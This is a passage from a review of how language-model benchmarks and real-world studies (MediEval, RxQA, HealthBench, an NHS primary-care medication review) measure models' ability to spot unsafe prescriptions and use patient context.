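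The swapped profiles cannot show whether the models used the new facts correctly, because the researchers kept the original labels. If the man's warfarin prescription appears with the profile of someone who takes no aspirin, "safe" may be the right answer, but the test would count it as wrong. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because their labels change with the patient.

### Fewer false alarms, except on real patients

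Models raised fewer false alarms after they were trained to write out a check before deciding. The model first describes the relevant facts about the drug and how they apply to the patient. Then, for each of the 17 risks, it writes the evidence before marking the risk as present or absent. This training lowered Qwen3-4B's false alarm rate from 24.6% to 17.1%, and the model still caught 97.1% of unsafe prescriptions. The rate did not fall when the steps were put in the prompt instead (24.9%) or when the model got extra training without the check (26.3%). The result supports Hou and colleagues' proposal to attach each warning to the fact that triggers it.

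The improvement did not carry over to real patients. Khosravi and colleagues took 1,618 patient–drug pairs from reports of drug side effects, a US health survey and hospital records, and used fixed rules to classify each prescription as safe or unsafe. The table shows the false alarm rates of Qwen3-14B, which had the highest accuracy on the invented cases (94.5%) after learning to write the check.

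| Source of safe cases | Untrained | Trained to write the check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| Side-effect reports | 67.4% | 95.6% |
| Health survey | 57.7% | 90.7% |
| Hospital records | 57.5% | 97.9% |

The rules were rough, so some of these alarms may have been justified. But the same rules applied to both versions of the model, and training clearly made the problem worse. The researchers suggest that the simpler invented profiles encouraged models to equate patient detail with risk. The instructions to Claude were meant to prevent this. The trained model named the specific hazard in 79% to 91% of the unsafe real cases, compared with 11% to 20% before training. However, this measure doesn't penalize a model for also naming several other risks.

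The largest model in the study was Llama-3.3-70B, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models. But they show that a model can score high on tidy patient profiles and still give nearly useless warnings on real ones.

### MediEval: medically true or supported by the record

Qu and Färber built MediEval from real records, 2,015 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. The model reads the parts of a discharge summary that cover the patient's diagnoses, history and treatment, followed by a medical statement. It must decide whether the statement is medically true and whether the record supports it. Software creates the statements from a medical knowledge base by swapping or recombining drugs and diseases. The paper's examples all concern acid reflux:

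| Combination | Statement | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | Omeprazole treats reflux | Reflux treated with omeprazole |
| True but unsupported | Aluminium hydroxide, an antacid, treats reflux | Reflux, but no aluminium hydroxide |
| False but apparently supported | Atenolol, a blood pressure drug, treats reflux | Both reflux and atenolol |
| False and unsupported | Insulin treats reflux | Reflux, but no insulin |

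The second row is the closest match to a misleading reference fact. Aluminium hydroxide treats reflux, but a model that labels the statement as supported has turned that general fact into a claim about this patient.

The match is only partial, because "supported" means that the record documents a treatment, not that the treatment is suitable. The patient in the aluminium hydroxide example had already tried another antacid, Tums, without relief. She also had a temporary kidney injury, which could matter because the kidneys clear aluminium. MediEval does not test whether a model would connect either fact with the drug. It could also class a dangerous prescription as supported. If a doctor had given metformin to a patient with failing kidneys, the statement that metformin treats type 2 diabetes would be true and in the record. Only 1,250 of the 37,144 test and training items concern contraindications.

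Qu and Färber report how often a model wrongly called statements true and supported. They give separate rates for statements that were true but unsupported and statements that were false but apparently supported. All the models in the table had first been trained on the task.

| Model | Unsupported truths called supported | Falsehoods called true and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.5% | 15.3% |
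| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with CoRFu | 18.2% | 0.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B had the best overall accuracy before CoRFu, at 73.9%, but not the lowest rate of either error. For models without special training, the paper reports a first-error rate of 19.3% for GPT-5 and 46.7% for GPT-4o. Both figures are doubtful. GPT-4o's other reported scores are possible only if it labelled every unsupported truth correctly, which contradicts the 46.7% rate, and GPT-5's scores have a similar conflict.

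CoRFu (Counterfactual Risk-Aware Fine-tuning) is Qu and Färber's remedy. The model sees pairs of statements about a patient and learns to prefer the one that is true and supported. Let S measure how much more strongly the model prefers the right statement than it did before this training. For each pair, training tries to minimise

−log σ(S) + λS², where the second term applies only if S is below zero.

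The function σ converts S to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is direct preference optimisation, a standard method. The second term penalises a confident mistake much more than a narrow one, since the penalty at S = −4 is 16 times the penalty at S = −1.

The best version paired supported truths with unsupported ones. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 across the four combinations from 61.5% to 77.9%. The standard method without the penalty raised the rate of the first error to 32.7%. With CoRFu, the model still labeled nearly one in five unsupported truths as supported. The training also always favors what the record documents, so it would not teach a model to flag a harmful medicine that the patient already takes.

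### RxQA: when looking up the drug is not enough

Palepu and colleagues at Google built RxQA from US drug labels and the BNF. It has 600 multiple-choice questions, 400 of them long. For each long question, a Gemini model listed the difficulties of using a drug, invented a patient who would raise some of them, and wrote a question about that patient. The researchers told it to avoid questions that someone could answer just by looking up the drug. They kept only questions that Gemini got right with the drug's label and wrong without it, and pharmacists then revised them. The label therefore usually contains the necessary facts, but the person or model answering has to work out which ones apply.

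In one example, a 68-year-old woman has hives, swelling, dizziness and a blood pressure of 90/60 after a bee sting. She takes medicines for diabetes, high blood pressure and allergies. The model must choose the best first dose of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and how to give it. But her symptoms suggest anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction for which the first treatment is adrenaline. None of the four options includes adrenaline. Because the question already specifies the drug, a model could answer correctly without recognising that she may have anaphylaxis.

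The researchers tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, and primary care doctors. The doctors received the relevant label for the second attempt, while AMIE had to retrieve information itself.

| | Easier questions, from memory | Easier, with references | Harder questions, from memory | Harder, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 52.8% | 73.8% | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors | 46.5% | 67.4% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

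References raised scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but only 6 or 7 on the harder ones, for both AMIE and the doctors. This fits the idea that the harder questions depend more on relating the drug label to the patient. But pharmacists rated the difficulty, and they could have rated a question as harder for other reasons, such as an ambiguous label. The scores are from March 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

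### HealthBench: asking for missing context

In all the tests above, the model has to answer from the information it receives. The health conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, may lack an important fact. One of the benchmark's seven themes is context-seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026) defines as recognising that key information is missing and asking for the most informative part of it.

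Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. The criteria in this table are invented for an example in which someone asks which antibiotic to take for a bladder infection and doesn't mention that they take warfarin.

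| Criterion | Points | Recommends co-trimoxazole at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about other medicines and kidney disease | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Names a standard antibiotic | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a dose without knowing the other medicines | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Score out of 17 | | 3 (18%) | 12 (71%) |

Asking first gets the higher score here because these criteria give it a lot of weight. In a conversation where the criteria give it little weight, a model could score well without asking. An overall HealthBench score therefore does not show how often a model asks for the information it needs.

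The recent scores are overall scores from HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives 43.7 for replies written by physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Among newer models, Vellum, a software company, lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 60.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 56.6%. Vellum's figures are adjusted for reply length, so the two sets may not be directly comparable.

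The choice of grader also affects scores, by enough that it could easily change a ranking. OpenAI graded the original HealthBench with GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a different grader scored the same model 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions.

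OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether models ask for missing context. Physicians compared replies from several models with replies that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant's replies less often failed to ask for needed context than those from the older models or the physicians. This suggests that models can learn to ask, though OpenAI was testing its own product. A single written reply also may not show how well doctors ask questions, because they usually work with a record or a patient in front of them.

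### The same infection in five tests

The designs detect different mistakes. The table shows how each could present the 72-year-old on warfarin whose doctor wants to treat a bladder infection.

| Test | What the model would see | Mistake it could detect | Mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A paragraph that mentions warfarin, and a choice of antibiotics | Choosing co-trimoxazole | Overlooking warfarin in a long record |
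| MedGuardBench | A 20-field profile and a prescription for co-trimoxazole | Calling the prescription safe | Failing to suggest a better antibiotic |
| MediEval | A discharge summary and the statement that co-trimoxazole treats bladder infections | Claiming the patient received it when the record doesn't mention it | Ignoring the interaction with warfarin |
| RxQA | A paragraph about the patient, with or without drug references | Failing to apply the label's interaction warning | Failing to ask for a missing kidney test |
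| HealthBench | A conversation that may not mention warfarin | Failing to ask about other medicines | Misreading a long medication list |

In most of these tests, someone has already gathered the relevant facts. MediEval requires some searching, but its extracts are at most 2,827 tokens long (a few pages), and the researchers chose which sections to include. Palepu and colleagues cite automated tests in which general-purpose models diagnosed patients much less accurately when they had to collect the information themselves than when they read a finished case. Khosravi and colleagues mention a newer medication benchmark, ATLAS, that involves questioning the patient.

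## Medication reviews on real NHS records

A pharmacist reviewing a patient's medicines has to start from the whole record. The NHS in England calls this check a Structured Medication Review. The Royal College of Pharmacy's *RCPharm calls for action* (2026) describes these reviews as vital for the patients most at risk from taking many medicines, and warns that funding changes have made it harder to tell whether those patients receive them.

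In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave this task to a language model, using real patients' records.

### The patients, the model and the judge

The records came from 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They contained coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, averaging about 1,010 per patient. They had no free-text clinical notes, although some prescriptions carried short instructions.

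The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It ran inside a secure system that patient data could not leave, and it had no access to the BNF or NICE guidelines. It received each patient's record in date order and had to list the safety problems, cite evidence for each one and propose a specific action.

The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000:

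- 100 whose records matched a known pattern of risky prescribing, such as warfarin with an antibiotic;
- 100 who matched none of these patterns but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity;
- 100 others who matched none of the patterns, half of whom the model had flagged as needing action.

The final sample has 277 patients, after 23 were dropped because of poor data. It was chosen to include many complicated patients, so its percentages don't describe a typical GP practice.

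One experienced clinician, who had no part in building the system, judged every review. The clinician read the model's answer and the same record the model was given, marked each problem the model reported as right or wrong, noted any it had missed and assessed the proposed action.

The team had first tried to get the right answers from the records themselves. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines changed after past reviews coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. Later prescriptions were therefore almost no guide to whether a review had found a problem, which is also a reason to distrust benchmarks that treat them as the right answer.

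### From noticing a problem to acting on it

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients. The table follows those patients through three increasingly strict tests.

| What the model got right | Patients | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| It noticed that the patient had a problem | 206 | 100% |
| It also identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| It also proposed the right action | 71 | 34.5% |

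The other 71 patients had no problem that needed action, and the model correctly recommended no action for 59 of them. Adding these 59 to the 71 in the bottom row gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

Reviews for 85 patients failed the second test, more than failed any other test. In 57, the model named both real and false problems. In the other 28, it named only real problems but missed at least one other. Among the 121 reviews that passed, the proposed action was only partly right in 46 and wrong in four.

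This standard is strict because a review fails if it misses one problem, even if its advice on the most dangerous problem was sound. The model did better on textbook patterns of risky prescribing. Among the 52 patients for whom the clinician agreed that such a pattern needed action, the model identified the pattern in 43 and proposed the right action in 40.

The 100% in the top row is the least reliable figure. A clinician who has just read the model's answer will more readily agree that a problem exists, and may overlook one that the model didn't mention. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, and the results support this suspicion. The model again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged at first, but only 62.9% of those it hadn't flagged at first remained unflagged. If the first run hadn't influenced the clinician, later runs should agree with the clinician's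 verdicts about as often as the first did. The researchers estimate that later runs would agree on whether there was a problem for 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw.

Reviews were worse for more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores fell similarly with age and the number of conditions, but these two factors and the number of medicines are too closely linked to separate their effects. Part of the decline may be because the model has more chances to miss a problem when a patient has more of them.

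### Missing drug knowledge or unused context

The researchers found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too little information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a drug for rheumatic disease, without asking the specialist in charge |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines in a very frail woman |
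| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as a duplicate |
| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |
| Getting a drug or guideline fact wrong | 25 | Believing that an angina tablet contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |

Normand and colleagues class only the failures in the last row as factual errors. They class the other 153 as failures of contextual reasoning, about six for every factual error.

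The ratio depends on how the failures are classified. The first row includes nine cases in which the model missed a specific hazard, such as a patient taking methotrexate without the folic acid that should accompany it. The fourth includes four in which it abruptly stopped a drug that patients must reduce gradually. These could easily be gaps in drug knowledge. The researchers describe the third row as a gap in the model's knowledge of UK practice. Counting all 43 of these failures as missing knowledge gives 68 due to missing knowledge and 110 due to unused context. Unused context would still be the larger cause, but by less than two to one.

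Some failures involved a drug rule with exact conditions. A 68-year-old man took the full dose of apixaban, and the model recommended a lower one because of his kidney function. The rule for lowering the dose also requires an age of at least 80 or a low body weight, and he met neither condition. Doctors in the Korean apixaban study often made the same mistake, which resembles the deactivation failures in MedPIC-Bench.

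The prompt probably caused some of the overconfidence. It required an action to resolve the danger directly, and it didn't allow the model to refer the patient to a specialist without also stating what should happen. Its example of a good answer began with an order to stop verapamil, a heart drug, immediately. The model gave the same order for a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, and this was the only failure the clinician graded as potentially severe. Heart failure is a good reason to avoid verapamil, but she may have needed it to control her heart rate. The clinician wanted the doctor to find out why she took it and discuss safer alternatives with a specialist. Normand and colleagues accept that their demand for decisive answers may have contributed to such failures.

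Most of the failures were less dangerous. If a doctor had followed the advice without checking it, the clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of them, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%.

### An antibiotic, two ramipril tablets and four stopped medicines

An 84-year-old woman took warfarin and the statin simvastatin. Her prescription for the antibiotic flucloxacillin included an instruction to stop simvastatin during the course. The model identified simvastatin as one of her active medicines and recommended stopping it immediately, even though she had already been told to stop it.

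The model had the same record as the clinician but failed to use a fact in it. Its advice could cause harm even though it repeats what the prescriber had arranged. A doctor who acted on it by deleting simvastatin from the patient's prescriptions could leave her without the drug after the antibiotic course ended. The published case covers only the statin, so it doesn't show whether the model also recommended the extra INR test that someone on warfarin needs when starting an antibiotic.

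A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets. Her doctor intended the two to add up to 3.75 mg, a dose no single tablet provides. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third.

The model's instructions included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that no single tablet supplies. In a similar case, the model still advised replacing a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet of perindopril with a 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist.

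Always adding the strengths together would not work either. A pregnant 30-year-old woman had two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine, one for 225 mg once a day and one for 150 mg twice a day. The model added them to get 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. But one prescription had replaced the other, and her record showed that she was not taking them together.

An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty. Nine months earlier, she had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model listed all four as missing and recommended restarting them.

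Each recommendation follows from a sound reference fact about heart disease, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate planning for the end of her life. As in the palliative care trial of statins, the question was whether treatment still benefited the patient. The prompt had also listed preventive medicines in very frail patients among the issues that need no action.

The clinician's reading is plausible, but the record contained no explicit decision to withdraw treatment. Beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors can also relieve the symptoms of heart failure. A cautious reviewer would have asked why she stopped them before deciding whether to restart them.

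### What the record leaves out

A coded record often leaves out whether the patient took a drug, why the doctor prescribed it and what the patient wanted. The table separates failures that more data could prevent from those that need a different remedy.

| What the model needed to know | Case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines supplied elsewhere | A woman of 39 with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her GP record, and the model urged starting it | Hospital prescribing records |
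| An earlier decision and the patient's wishes | The frail woman's four stopped medicines | Letters and notes, if anyone wrote the reasons down |
| An informal instruction | The note to stop simvastatin | Better use of the existing record |
| The patient's situation today | A woman on the contraceptive pill had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier | Asking her |
| How doctors make up a dose | The two ramipril tablets | Knowledge of tablet strengths and prescribing practice |

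Knowledge of how care works can sometimes make up for missing data. The woman with type 1 diabetes could not have managed without insulin, and her record showed that she used a glucose sensor. A UK clinician would infer that a hospital team was supplying her insulin, probably for a pump. The model concluded from the missing prescription that she was not receiving any. If a GP had followed its advice without asking her, she could have ended up with two supplies of insulin, which is dangerous in excess.

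Normand and colleagues conclude that larger knowledge bases and better retrieval would not fix most of the failures. A drug database would correct the model's error about the angina tablet's ingredients, and retrieving the patient's record would add little when the model already had it. But the researchers did not test a version that could retrieve information, read free-text notes or ask questions, so they based this conclusion on how they classified the failures. They had less than a month between finalising the system and losing access to the data.

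The study also tested other models, using an automated score based on the clinician's judgments. The main model scored 0.46, a smaller version of it 0.33, and Google's MedGemma-27B 0.24. Giving the main model more time to reason lowered its score slightly, to 0.44. All of these models are much weaker than today's best, which would probably make fewer of the factual errors and could pick up more of what is in the notes, but would still have no access to decisions that nobody recorded.

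### Pharmacists working with a model

A pharmacist who checks the model's advice could supply some of the missing context. *Large language model as clinical decision support system*, the test across 16 specialties, compared pharmacists with and without a model on invented hospital cases with a median of 13 medication orders per case. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital.

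| Reviewer | 16-specialty test: errors correctly identified | Outpatient test: prescriptions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 82.6% |
| Model alone | 51% | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 97.2% |

The combination did best in both. In the 16-specialty test, it also caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone. However, only six pharmacists took part, and the overall differences between the three ways of working could be due to chance (p = 0.38).

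Pharmacists identified 52% of dosing errors alone and 43% with the model's help. The difference may be due to chance, but *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* suggests that the model's general training data lacked reliable dosing guidance. A pharmacist who trusts a wrong suggestion from the model can abandon a correct judgment.

The pharmacists in that test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval, even though the study's abstract describes its models as retrieval-based. Access to hospital drug guides had improved the other four models but lowered Claude's accuracy from 51% to 49%. The pharmacists therefore benefited from the model's second check, not from retrieved documents.

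The outpatient study produced much clearer gains. Two junior pharmacists found 34 of 62 inappropriate prescriptions without the model and 61 with it, and the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. The model was Qwen3-14B, a small one. Software gave it the official product information for each drug, which reduced the share of prescriptions on which it made false statements from 19.7% to 4.7%.

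But the task needed little patient context. The median prescription had two drugs, and the system had no access to the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or kidney function. Most of the errors were drugs that didn't match the recorded diagnosis, which a reviewer can check against the product information. The sample contained no confirmed contraindications and no significant drug interactions, so the study can't show whether the pair would have caught the kind of error that affects patients with several conditions.

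The pharmacists who checked the model's warnings also made mistakes. They dismissed ten of its 15 false alarms but accepted the other five, and they overrode one correct warning. Liu and colleagues caution that busy pharmacists may look less carefully at prescriptions the model hasn't flagged.

Evidence from working clinics gives more reason for caution. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a model gave advice inside the record software. Physicians judged that its management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes had fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft.
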